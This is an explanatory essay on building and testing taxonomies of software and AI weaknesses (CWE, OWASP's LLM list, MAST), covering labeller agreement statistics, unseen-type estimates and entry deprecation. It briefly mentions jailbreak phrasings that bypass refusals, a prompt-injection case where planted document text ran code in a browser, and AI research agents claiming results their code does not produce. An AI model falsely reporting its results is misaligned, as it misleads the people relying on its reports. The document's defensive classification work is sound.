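CWE also has examples of the opposite mistake. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder". An attacker who puts it in a file name may reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use, which is the weakness in CWE-22. Besides this base entry, CWE has 12 entries, from CWE-24 to CWE-35, for different strings that an attacker might type, such as `../filedir`, `/../filedir`, and paths with backslashes or extra dots.

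The strings matter to someone testing a filter. Suppose a program deletes every `../` from a file name but goes through the name only once. If an attacker types `....//`, the program deletes the `../` inside it, and the remaining characters form a new `../`. A tester who tried only the simplest string would miss this. But one repair works for all 12 entries, which is to have the program work out which file the path leads to and then check that the file is in the permitted folder. The strings would be more useful as a list of tests under CWE-22.

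Giving each jailbreak phrasing its own entry would repeat this mistake on a much larger scale, because natural language allows far more variation than file paths do. A prompt with ten replaceable words and five choices for each has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly 10 million. Most entries would never apply to a second case. They would also encourage developers to block one phrasing at a time, even though an attacker can change a word faster than a developer can update a filter.

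A practical rule is to split an entry only when its parts need different methods of detection or repair. Two English phrasings that bypass a model's refusals for the same reason belong in one entry. A model's failure to refuse in other languages deserves a separate entry because it needs its own tests and training examples. Developers can list the individual phrasings under the relevant entry as tests to rerun on the next version of the model.

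## Testing whether people label cases alike

Two people who read the same incident report can choose different entries from the taxonomy, even when the entries have clear definitions and a sensible level of detail. Any count of incidents then depends partly on who did the labelling. Designers can measure this disagreement by having several people label the same cases separately and comparing their labels.

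### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two labellers agree. It flatters a taxonomy with few entries, because people who labelled at random would still agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the labellers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications* (El Emam and Wieczorek, 1998) treats values below 0.4 as inadequate, above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. These thresholds are conventions, and a "good" kappa may still be too low for a particular decision.

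Suppose two people each assign 100 AI incidents to one of four taxonomy entries. "No approval step" and "unneeded permission" belong to the parent "weak control over actions", while "unverified data" and "unrepresentative data" belong to "weak training data". Each labeller uses every entry 25 times. The probability that both pick a given entry by chance is 0.25 × 0.25, so chance agreement across the four entries is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. If the labellers agree on 70 incidents, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.60.

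Now suppose that the two labellers chose entries with the same parent in 20 of the 30 disagreements. They then agree on the parent in 90 cases. Chance agreement between two equally used parents is 0.50, so kappa at that level is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. These labels could show fairly reliably whether a company's trouble lies in its controls or its training data, but less reliably whether it needs approval steps or narrower permissions.

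Labellers can agree on a high percentage of cases but have a low kappa when one answer is much more common than the others. If a failure is rare, two labellers can agree on nearly every conversation by leaving it unmarked. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), labels for a failure called "the drift" matched in about 94% of cases, but kappa was only about 0.3. If both labellers marked the drift equally often, these figures imply that they both marked it in only about a fifth of the conversations where at least one of them did.

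Cohen's kappa is for two people who both label every case. Krippendorff's alpha is needed when more people take part and some of them skip cases, or when some disagreements are worse than others. It compares the disagreement among the labels with the disagreement that would result from shuffling them among the cases:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the example above, alpha is also about 0.60. Alpha would be more useful for a field such as the confidence level of a causal label, because it can give less weight to a disagreement between "confirmed" and "supported" than to one between "confirmed" and "unknown". Researchers also use extensions of kappa for three or more labellers, such as Fleiss' kappa and Conger's kappa, which the blog Shape of Code describes.

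### Three tests of a software scheme

IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) in 1992. Researchers have tested one of its eight attributes, the defect type, more than the others. The defect type describes the correction that removed the defect. One of the seven types, "Checking", covers missing or incorrect validation, so the refund tool's missing date check would go there.

El Emam and Wieczorek studied three inspectors at a German company who reviewed the code of a data analysis program in pairs. Before each pair met, each inspector classified defects alone using a version of ODC adapted to the project. Kappa was 0.66 for the pair with 99 defects in common and 0.82 for the pair with 41.

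These are good results, but the test covered fewer than a quarter of the 605 defects that the pairs logged, because agreement could be measured only on defects that both inspectors had found. Those defects may well be easier to classify. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated labels for the rest, and kappa almost never fell as low as 0.6, though the simulation extrapolated from the defects that both had found. The higher kappa is also based on 41 shared defects, of which 27 concerned documentation, leaving 14 to test all the other categories.

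Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin had less success getting people to label defects alike in 2004. In their experiment, described in Falessi and Cantone's *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, eight people labelled 30 defects from a repository. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects. Henningsson and Wohlin concluded that the material they had provided was not good enough to produce agreement.

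Falessi and Cantone ran a larger experiment in 2006. They trained 112 second-year students for six hours, then gave each student 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect and a comment showing the fix. On average, 69% of the students chose the most popular type for a given defect. Two students labeling the same defect had a 43% chance of choosing different types.

The students seldom noticed the ambiguity. They could give no type, or two, if they were unsure, but they gave exactly one 97% of the time. A designer therefore can't find unclear definitions just by asking labellers which cases they found difficult. Agreement also varied widely between types. For "checking" defects, 83% of labels matched the most common choice, compared with 48% for "algorithm" defects.

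The German inspectors knew the program they were working on and could reach a common understanding over many meetings. Most people who label AI incidents have never seen the system's code or met the other labellers, so they are more like Henningsson and Wohlin's participants. They also usually lack the comment showing the fix.

### How well CWE labels hold up

Before the 2025 Top 25, a scan flagged 9,468 records for relabelling because their labels were too general or often misused, or because a keyword search suggested a different weakness. MITRE asked the 281 organisations that had published these records to review them, and offered more specific suggestions from a language model. It received feedback on only 2,459.

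This clean-up was useful, but it doesn't measure agreement. The scan looked for doubtful records, so the flagged share of 24% isn't an error rate. A reviewer who has already seen a suggestion also isn't choosing independently. MITRE's team found that one organisation, with 1,884 records in the set, often gave both the correct narrow entry and its parent. Before a test starts, a designer has to decide whether giving both counts as agreeing with a labeller who gave only the narrow entry.

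Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* They built CWEAgent, a tool that uses language models to read a vulnerability's advisory, code and fix, then choose a CWE entry. They compared its choices with the NVD's labels for 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software and had another model judge each disagreement.

| Result | Share of records |
|---|---|
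| Both labels are the same | 49.7% |
| The labels differ, but both are defensible | 31.4% |
| The NVD is right and the tool is wrong | 15.3% |
| The evidence contradicts the NVD's label | 3.6% |

With so many entries to choose from, chance agreement is only a few per cent, so an exact match rate of 49.7% corresponds to a kappa slightly under 0.5. Yet the NVD's labels are rarely clearly wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed the 564 records in the last row by hand and confirmed 434 errors, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.87. The judging model probably missed some errors, because it had caught 42 of 50 known errors in an earlier trial.

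The most common error, accounting for 23.1% of confirmed errors, was labeling the consequence instead of the cause. In one case, a program could reuse a nonce, a number that an encryption method should use only once with a given key. Attackers could then recover an authentication key. The NVD labeled this "exposure of sensitive information", although CWE has an entry for reusing a nonce.

In the example with four entries, comparing labels at the parent level removed most of the disagreement. Doing the same would not resolve most of the confirmed errors in the NVD, because 80.5% of the corrections change the label to one in a different family of weaknesses. It should help more with the defensible differences, many of which arise because one entry is broader than the other. A designer needs results at both the entry and parent levels to tell these situations apart.

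Agreement also depends heavily on the kind of weakness. The tool and the NVD matched exactly on 82% of records in the family that includes cross-site scripting and SQL injection, but on only 18% in the authorisation family. The tool was wrong in about half of the authorisation cases. This suggests that AI agent failures may be hard to label consistently, because missing approval steps and excessive permissions are more like authorisation errors than cross-site scripting. Limiting a study to serious vulnerabilities wouldn't improve agreement, since critical and medium-severity records had almost the same match rate.

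In one of the confirmed errors, an AI application displayed a model's answers without cleaning them, so text planted in a document could run code in the user's browser. The NVD's record has two labels for cross-site scripting and a third for command injection, CWE-77. Nong and colleagues count the third as an error because the application ran no system command. But MITRE has recommended CWE-77 for most prompt injection cases, so the analyst may have been following that advice. Better training would not resolve this disagreement, because the instructions conflict.

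### Labels for AI failures

The best-known study of labeller agreement on AI failures tested MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways that multi-agent AI systems fail. Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed it from more than 200 tasks with six expert labellers. They tested agreement in rounds, revising the definitions between them, until kappa reached 0.88.

This method finds vague wording early, and any designer could copy it. But the final number probably overstates how well new labellers would agree, because the original labellers had discussed the difficult cases and helped shape the definitions. Also, a team that repeats a test until agreement is high will sometimes stop after a round in which agreement was high by chance.

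Cemri and colleagues then had a language model apply the taxonomy. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), the model matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most runs. *Ask Your Advisor* reused the taxonomy, adding a label for each run's primary failure mode, and reports exact agreement of 87.5% on that label.

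*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) kept MAST's definitions and judging instructions but replaced the model that applied them. It found that training reduced the share of conversations with coordination failures from 67.8% to 62.0%. The kappa of 0.77 was measured with the original model and may not hold for its replacement. A constant bias would affect both percentages in much the same way, so the drop could still be real. Checking the percentages themselves would require comparing the new model's labels with human labels.

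Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, provide a more detailed test. Their taxonomy has 65 failure types and separate axes for the source of a failure, the stage of work and the agent's capability. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. The final human labellers did much better:

| Axis | Kappa, 150 failures from GitHub | Kappa, 80 failures from research papers |
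|---|---|---|
| Source: the agent, its surroundings or both | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of work | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Agent capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Failure type | 0.65 | 0.72 |

All eight values count as good, even for the type, which has 65 options. The axes rank differently depending on the material, so a designer who tested only published research would have concluded that the stage was the weakest axis. Li and colleagues also had a language model review the whole dataset, and they report its agreement with the human labeller separately from agreement between people.

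They also estimated how many of their cases MAST could express, using two methods on the same 50 failures. A type-by-type comparison suggested that MAST could not express 33 of them, while an inspection of each case suggested 39. The two methods agreed on 36 cases, for a kappa of only 0.32. Claims that one taxonomy covers more than another therefore need an agreement test too.

Several other studies from 2026 found that agreement varies with what people label. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs by AI agents. They matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm, but only 67.3% of the time for the failure mode. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with the kappas above. Still, the difference fits the earlier finding that people see consequences more easily than mechanisms.

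*Repair or Resample?* (2026) had three people label 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Pairs of labellers chose the same primary category 90% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.62, which suggests that one category was very common. When labellers could choose several categories for a case, their sets matched exactly only 65% of the time. One category had a kappa of just 0.37 and accounted for 86 of the 123 labels added in the final review, so labellers were probably overlooking it. Prompting them to check for it in every case would help more than clarifying its boundary with neighbouring categories.

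Experts can disagree too. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.40. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), alpha was 0.72 when labellers identified which agent caused a failure and 0.64 when they identified the step where it began. They then discussed the cases until they were unanimous. This probably improved the labels, but the final dataset alone doesn't show which cases they first disagreed on.

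The large public AI collections provide less evidence of whether people label cases alike. Slattery and colleagues had a single expert reviewer extract and code the risks in the MIT repository, so there is no second set of labels to compare. Readers can't judge the counts from OWASP's classifiers without knowing how often people would have chosen the same categories. This agreement matters particularly for prompt injection, where labelling might partly explain the gap between the vote and the data.

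A machine classifier labelled the Replit case for the AI Incident Database. A person's raw agreement with that classifier could be high largely by chance, because one label, "lack of capability or robustness", dominates its domain. Suppose the person and the classifier each give that label to 90% of incidents and the same second label to the rest. They would agree on 82% of incidents by chance alone. If they agreed on 90%, kappa would be only 0.44.

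### When agreement misleads

Two labellers can agree completely, and so have a perfect kappa, when both are wrong. For example, two analysts who read only the description of the encryption flaw may both choose "exposure of sensitive information" because the description mentions the stolen key. Only someone who looked at the code would see that both had labelled the consequence of the flaw, not the flaw itself.

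Joint training can create the same problem. If an instructor teaches a group to file every case involving hostile text under prompt injection, the group will label the refund case consistently and never record the missing date check. People trained elsewhere might disagree with them, which would lower the kappa but reveal the mistake.

The best way to check labellers' accuracy is to give them cases where a repair has already confirmed the cause. They would see the original evidence but not the result of the repair. Such cases are scarce and tend to involve ordinary software, so good results on them would not prove that people can identify weaknesses inside a trained model.

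Labellers can't reliably agree on reports that omit the facts they need, however good the definitions are. Suppose 30 of 100 reports omit the fact that distinguishes four equally common entries. Even if two labellers agree on all of the other 70, they will agree by luck on only about a quarter of the 30. Expected agreement is therefore at most 77.5%, and expected kappa is at most 0.70.

An "unknown" option lets labellers agree that the evidence is insufficient. It can also raise kappa, because labellers who choose "unknown" for every hard case will agree with each other but learn very little about those cases. The share of "unknown" labels should therefore appear next to every agreement figure.

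More evidence doesn't always increase agreement. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, kappa was 0.84 for labels based only on what the study calls signals, 0.62 for those based on the transcript and 0.77 for those based on both. A short list of signals may lead labellers to the same answer, whereas a transcript leaves more room for interpretation. The higher agreement doesn't mean that labels based on signals are more accurate. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research, points out that many failures leave no trace in the agent's final report. An agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, and labellers who read only the report could all agree that nothing went wrong.

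### Models as labellers

Language models can label far more cases than people can. CWEAgent takes about a minute and costs about seven cents per record, including gathering evidence. Falessi and Cantone's students already had the evidence and still needed about five minutes per defect.

CWEAgent chose the right entry for 85 of 100 test vulnerabilities. The same underlying model got only 46 right when it answered from a single prompt without gathering evidence. Much of the improvement therefore came from CWEAgent's procedure of collecting the advisory, code and fix, then comparing the mechanism with each plausible entry. The same approach could work for an AI taxonomy, with tool logs, prompts and permission records as the evidence.

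The 85% figure is probably higher than ordinary use would produce. Two researchers built the test set by keeping only vulnerabilities for which both agreed that the NVD's label was clearly right. This gave them trustworthy answers but removed the ambiguous cases that cause most disagreements.

Nong and colleagues chose not to train their tool on the NVD's labels. A classifier trained on those labels also picks up the NVD's labeling habits, such as choosing a broad entry or a consequence, and will then appear accurate when researchers test it on more NVD labels. The same could happen with AI incidents. If people label every leak that began with a planted email as information disclosure, a model trained on those examples will do the same, and its labels won't show how many leaks involved prompt injection.

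Models can also disagree with each other. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models the same definitions, the final answers of multi-agent systems and the correct answers, and the models disagreed on which detailed failure had occurred. Some of this disagreement may be another effect of limited evidence, because the models saw only the systems' final answers. Getting the same label from several runs of one model shows only that the model is consistent, since repeated errors would also look like agreement.

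A sensible approach is to have a model suggest labels for the whole collection and have people label a random sample without seeing the suggestions. If people review only the labels the model gives with low confidence, they will miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

### A test protocol

The following procedure would suit a draft weakness taxonomy for AI:

1. **Recruit at least three labellers from outside the author group.** Include the kinds of people who will use the taxonomy, such as an incident responder and a model developer. Give them the published definitions and no private coaching, since later users won't have any.
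2. **Choose cases that nobody used to write or revise the definitions.** Draw most of them at random, then add a separate set for rare entries.
3. **Fix the evidence and the rules in advance.** Everyone receives the same documents for a case. The rules state whether people may choose several entries, whether a parent counts as a match for its child, and when to answer "unknown".
4. **Keep the first labels.** The labellers work alone and note the evidence for each choice. They may discuss the cases later, but the agreement figures come from the labels they gave before talking.
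5. **Report each field and level separately.** Component, stage and mechanism each need their own result, and so do parents and their children. Report thin cases separately as well.
6. **Check some labels against confirmed causes.** This is the only step that tests accuracy.

The CWE CVE Benchmark, a community project to compare tools that assign CWE labels, similarly requires results by level of detail, partial credit for related entries, and scores with and without records that contain little information. It also requires "known-good" reference labels, but its to-do list still includes defining that term. Designers of an AI taxonomy would face the same difficulty, so the sixth step uses cases with a confirmed repair instead of labels that experts merely agree on.

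The number of cases needed depends on how precise the result has to be. In the example with a kappa of 0.60, 100 cases give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.72, so the true value could be well below the threshold for good agreement. With 400 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.54 to 0.66. At five minutes a case, three people would need 100 hours in total to label 400 cases, and AI incidents will often take longer to label than short pieces of code.

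Rare entries need extra cases even then. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that random samples of 50 failed runs included all 17 of its broader categories but only 81% of its 26 most detailed labels. It took 2,000 runs to include 99% of those labels. If an entry applies to one incident in 100, there is a 61% chance that a random sample of 50 won't contain it, in which case the test can't assess its definition.

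A confusion table of the labels shows which entries people mix up. The one below is for the example with four entries. Rows are the first labeller's choices, columns are the second's, and the cases they agree on are in bold.

| | No approval step | Unneeded permission | Unverified data | Unrepresentative data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No approval step** | **15** | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unneeded permission** | 8 | **14** | 1 | 2 |
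| **Unverified data** | 1 | 1 | **21** | 2 |
| **Unrepresentative data** | 1 | 2 | 2 | **20** |

Of the 30 disagreements, 16 are between the two entries about control over actions. Merging the two entries would raise kappa from 0.60 to 0.78. El Emam and Wieczorek found a smaller effect when they combined "data" and "assignment" defects, which developers had trouble telling apart. Kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73 for one pair of raters and stayed the same for the other. They suggested either merging the two types or defining the difference more clearly.

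For the AI entries, a clearer definition is better because a company fixes one weakness by adding an approval step and the other by removing a permission. The designer could tell labellers to choose "unneeded permission" if the agent could do its job without the permission, "no approval step" if it needs the permission but nobody has to confirm a dangerous action, and both if both conditions contributed. If labellers still can't apply the rule because reports rarely describe what the job required, the designer should add that question to the reporting form and, in the meantime, publish counts only for the parent category.

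The revised definitions then need to be tested on new cases and, if possible, with new labellers. The old cases would overstate agreement, because the designer wrote the new rule to settle them. It helps to set aside one group of cases at the start and not look at them until the definitions are final, so that the published kappa doesn't come from whichever round went best.

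## Adding new failures without breaking old labels

Even labellers who agree on every case can choose only from the existing entries. If a chatbot fails in a way nobody has described before, they may all file the case under the nearest entry, and their kappa, which measures agreement, will stay high.

No one can prove that a list of known weaknesses is complete, since people add entries only for cases they have found or imagined. Testing the list on more cases shows only that it covers those cases. A designer can, however, publish how often cases fit no entry. If that rate rises from one year to the next, users know that the list is falling behind the systems it describes, though not which weaknesses are missing.

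### Three kinds of unclassified case

Many schemes have a single "other" bin for cases that labellers couldn't place. Suppose a company collects 225 incidents and 40 end up there. Twenty-five of those reports have too little detail to classify, perhaps just a single line about an assistant that sent someone the wrong file. Seven have plenty of detail but match no entry. The last eight match two or more entries, and the labellers couldn't choose between them.

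Only seven incidents point to a missing entry, which is 3.5% of the 200 with enough detail to judge, so the gaps in the list are smaller than a reader might conclude from the 18% of incidents labelled "other". New entries would not help with the thin reports, which need a better reporting form, or with the eight ambiguous cases, which need a clearer boundary or permission to give two labels.

OWASP's incident data include 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, that lacked enough detail to classify, and 6,639 that had enough. Neither group shows whether OWASP's categories are complete. The first lacks the detail needed to tell, and a classifier that has to pick a category for every detailed record will assign one even to records that don't fit. Labellers, whether people or models, therefore need "no fitting entry" as a separate answer from "too little information".

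### Estimating how much is still unseen

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how often new types will turn up, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose analysts sort the company's 200 detailed incidents into types, and 12 of the types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

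The estimate treats one of the 200 incidents, removed at random, as if it were the next to arrive. That incident would look new only if none of the others shared its type, which is true of 12 of the 200 (6%). The estimate assumes that the real next incident will resemble the one removed.

The 6% is a share of future incidents, not the number of missing types. Twelve missing types might each cause one incident in 200, or 60 might each cause one in 1,000. The estimate is also imprecise. If another eight types occur exactly twice in the sample, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 11%. And a type new to the sample may already be on the list, if the list includes weaknesses that only researchers have demonstrated.

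The estimate also depends on how analysts treat the misfits. Suppose the seven incidents that match no entry are all different, so they make up seven of the 12 types seen once. If analysts put them in one bin, they count as a single type with seven cases. Only five types then occur once, and the estimate falls to 2.5%. The more misfits there are, the more the bin lowers the estimate, so analysts need to give each misfit its own short provisional description.

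Even careful analysts face three problems when they apply this to AI. The first is that the systems change. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP first drew up its list, but that agents had become the norm by 2026. If the company's 200 incidents all came from chatbots, the 6% applies only to chatbots. If half of next year's incidents involve agents, 30% of those are of unseen types, and the chatbot rate stays at 6%, the overall rate will be 18%, three times the estimate. Analysts can calculate a separate figure for each kind of system, but each figure will be based on fewer cases.

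Selective reporting is a second problem. A kind of failure that companies never report won't appear in the sample. Duplicate reports lower the estimate further. GCVE's *CWE-613*, a page of vulnerability records, lists a flaw in a time-tracking program under a GitHub number and notes that it also has a CVE number. If an analyst counted both records for six of the company's 12 one-off incidents, only six types would still occur once, and the estimate would drop to 6/206, or about 3%.

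The third problem is that the estimate depends on the abstraction level. If analysts sorted the same 200 incidents into a few broad classes, every class might contain several cases, and the estimate would be zero. If they split the types by which tool the agent called, 50 types might occur only once each, and the estimate would be 25%. A published estimate should therefore include the abstraction level used, and a comparison between two years should use the same level for both. The rule of splitting entries only when they need different detection or repair helps here, because each new type then requires a new test or safeguard.

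### CWE's permanent numbers

When a designer finds a gap, the list has to change even though people have already assigned labels from the old version. When MITRE withdraws an entry from CWE, it keeps the entry's number and page, marks the entry "deprecated", prohibits analysts from using it for vulnerabilities, and usually names a replacement.

CWE-613, Insufficient Session Expiration, shows why an entry might need this treatment after 19 years. It came into CWE in 2007 from another group's list of web security problems and covered websites that let a login session last too long. According to CWE (2026), analysts gradually extended it to sessions outside the web and to sessions that remain valid after the user logs out. There is evidence that some also used it for session fixation, a weakness with its own entry, in which an attacker gets a victim to use a session ID that the attacker already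 knows.

In version 5.0, MITRE split CWE-613 instead of widening it. Analysts now choose from a new family of entries, including one for timeouts that are too long and one for sessions that a product fails to end properly. The split makes sense because the repairs differ, but the old label alone doesn't show which new entry a record belongs under. Radical Notion's *CWE-613* counts 700 CVE records with that label.

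The split will also distort trends. Radical Notion counts 290 of these records for 2026 so far, against 84 for 2025. As analysts adopt the new entries, the count for CWE-613 should fall towards zero, which will make it look as if products have almost stopped leaving sessions open. Adding the successors' counts would correct most of this, though not for the old records that were really about session fixation. The fall may take a while, since one record is dated November 25, four weeks after MITRE withdrew the entry.

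MITRE's reason for withdrawing an entry largely determines what can happen to its old labels. OpenCVE's *Weaknesses* reproduces MITRE's reasons for several entries. MITRE gives a different reason for CWE-377, on insecure temporary files, which is that the entry identified the affected resource but not the mistake that made the file insecure. The entry also combined three earlier taxonomies that each meant something slightly different.

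| Reason | Example | Old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | CWE-423, the same as CWE-441 | Software can replace them |
| Too narrow | CWE-533, on server log files; see CWE-532 | Software can replace them, with some loss of detail |
| Several weaknesses combined | CWE-249; most of its content is now in CWE-785 | Somebody has to reread the cases |
| Resource named without the mistake | CWE-377 | Somebody has to reread the cases |

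Withdrawing an entry can leave other entries with a deprecated parent. According to MITRE, at least one live entry in version 5.0 still has the deprecated CWE-377 as its parent. A company's software may leave that entry's cases out of broader counts if it adds up child labels by parent but skips deprecated parents.

Permanent numbers let MITRE improve the wording of an entry without breaking its link to old records. MITRE renamed dozens of entries in version 5.0, including CWE-22 on file paths and CWE-89 on SQL injection. A company that had stored the names instead of the numbers would have to match its records to the entries again.

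Changes to an entry's meaning are harder to identify. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) reports "major" changes to 1,179 entries in version 5.0, but most changes beyond capitalisation and punctuation count as major. For CWE-9, the entry on EJB methods, only the references and detection information changed. MITRE separately flags changes to an entry's name, description or relationships, which is more helpful, but an editor can rewrite a description without altering which cases fit it. A note on whether any earlier case should now get a different label would be more useful to someone comparing two years.

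Editors also have to keep such notes up to date. Each CWE entry has a status field that shows how finished it is. In a 2021 message on The Mail Archive, Alec Summers wrote that the team had not actively maintained the field in years, and that a recent exercise had suggested users gave it much more weight than the team expected.

Changes in format need different treatment from changes in meaning. Version 5.0 reorganised CWE's data in ways that could break existing software, so MITRE published a draft and sample data in early September. It then released version 4.21 alongside 5.0 on October 28. Version 4.21 contains the update in the old format, with some of the new information reduced to notes, so companies can use the new entries before they rewrite their tools. But the two current versions have different numbers, and someone who sees "4.21" in a record may think it refers to an outdated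 list.

### OWASP's changing numbers

OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so an entry's identifier changes when its rank does. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) shows that LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in the 2023 edition, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. OWASP adds the year, as in "LLM06:2026", but that helps only if people copy it. DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, so both sets of numbers are in use. MITRE avoids this problem in its Top 25 by listing each weakness's fixed CWE number alongside its current rank.

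Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, System Prompt Leakage (LLM07) became Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08), and its scope widened. The old entry covered the developer's instructions to the model. The new one also covers other material that the application gives the model but hides from the user, such as tool descriptions and retrieved policy text.

Suppose a company has 20 leaks of system prompts and 15 leaks of tool descriptions in each of 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it files the tool description leaks under sensitive information disclosure. In 2026 it follows the new definition and files all 35 leaks under Hidden Context Exposure. The entry appears to have grown by 75%, and sensitive information disclosure appears to have fallen, although the number of leaks of each kind did not change.

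The company can check for this by relabelling the 2025 cases, or a random sample if there are too many, with the 2026 definition. When the relabelled 2025 figure is 35, the apparent growth disappears. If the company doesn't relabel, it should start a new line on the chart where the edition changes.

OWASP widened several other entries in 2026 instead of adding new ones. For example, it put attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have fragmented the list without any benefit. Mend.io agrees with the decision, which is probably right for a list of ten items that developers are supposed to remember. But nobody will be able to count the attacks hidden in images later unless the records also have a narrower label for them. Repeatedly extending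 an entry can also make it vague, as happened with CWE-613.

For earlier OWASP revisions, as for MITRE's deprecations, the question is whether software can convert the old labels. OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption, so software can relabel every old case. Insecure plugin design is harder to convert because OWASP split its concerns between excessive agency (what a tool may do) and supply chain (where the tool came from).

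OWASP replaced overreliance with misinformation in its 2025 edition, but relabelling every old overreliance case as misinformation would be wrong, because the focus moved from the user's behaviour to the model's output. If an employee acts on a chatbot's answer despite its warning that the answer is a guess, that is overreliance, but the chatbot has not misled anyone.

### Crosswalks between schemes

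A crosswalk is a table that matches the entries of one scheme with those of another. It lets a company that uses OWASP's list find the related CWE entries without labelling everything twice. OWASP's 2025 edition linked each entry to other frameworks. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces these links with a single appendix, which refers to a specific version of each framework. OWASP has also published a separate crosswalk to security, risk and compliance frameworks.

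A mapping can go out of date even when it specifies a version. The appendix dates from August, before MITRE withdrew CWE-613, so a mapping to that entry would now lead to a label that analysts may not use. But a reader who knows which version OWASP used can look up what has changed since, while a reader following an undated link might not realise that the entry once meant something else.

A crosswalk should also state how two entries are related, since few match exactly. Excessive agency, for instance, only partly overlaps with CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges. A company with 100 cases of excessive agency can't tell from a crosswalk how many belong under CWE-250, so somebody has to look at the cases.

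Chaining crosswalks is riskier still. Hidden Context Exposure overlaps with CWE-798, on hard-coded credentials, because developers sometimes put passwords in a model's instructions. CWE-798 also covers a router with a password built in at the factory, so following both links would connect hidden prompts to a device that contains no AI.

### Who decides on new entries

According to CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, anyone can ask to join a group by email, and CWE takes proposals for new definitions on a public mailing list. The AI working group exists to find and fill gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. MITRE's content team edits the entries.

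One new entry in version 5.0, CWE-1461, shows how much work this can involve. It covers hardware designs that behave differently in simulation than in the circuits built from them. MITRE credits 26 people with developing the entry, including five from Intel, three from NXP Semiconductors, several academics, and Bojanova, who is a critic of CWE. AI helped draft parts of the material, and experts reviewed and edited it.

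A fixed author team needs less discussion than an open process like CWE's. Microsoft's red team added seven failure modes for agents in 2026, while CWE's group of AI-specific weaknesses stayed at four. CWE can also grow quickly, as when MITRE added 16 weaknesses in the six months between versions 4.20 and 5.0. Its process seems to be slow mainly where people disagree about what the weakness is, as they do with attacks on AI.

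A small team should also be more consistent, because the same few people remember why they drew each boundary. But that consistency is far from guaranteed, since Microsoft's new modes still overlap. CWE has had many contributors over 20 years, and CWE-377 combined three different ideas. CWE's advantage is that people outside the editorial team can notice such a problem and have somewhere to report it.

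Interested parties can influence either arrangement. Chip makers know more than anyone about mistakes in chip design, but they also have a stake in how a public list describes them. OWASP has sponsors that sell AI security products, and Palo Alto Networks, another security company, contributes to the Top 10. A vendor would benefit from an entry that its product addresses, but these ties don't show that any company has shaped an entry to suit its products. The members of a fixed team may all work for the same company, in which case none of them has a reason to object to a definition that suits it. MITRE published the employers of nearly everyone who worked on CWE-1461, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

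A new kind of AI failure can spread through many products while a working group is still discussing its definition. A small editorial team could therefore give the failure a provisional entry and a permanent number within days, so that people can start labelling cases. A wider group could settle the definition later. If that group decides the entry duplicates an older one, the team can keep the number and point it to the older entry, as CWE-423 points to CWE-441.
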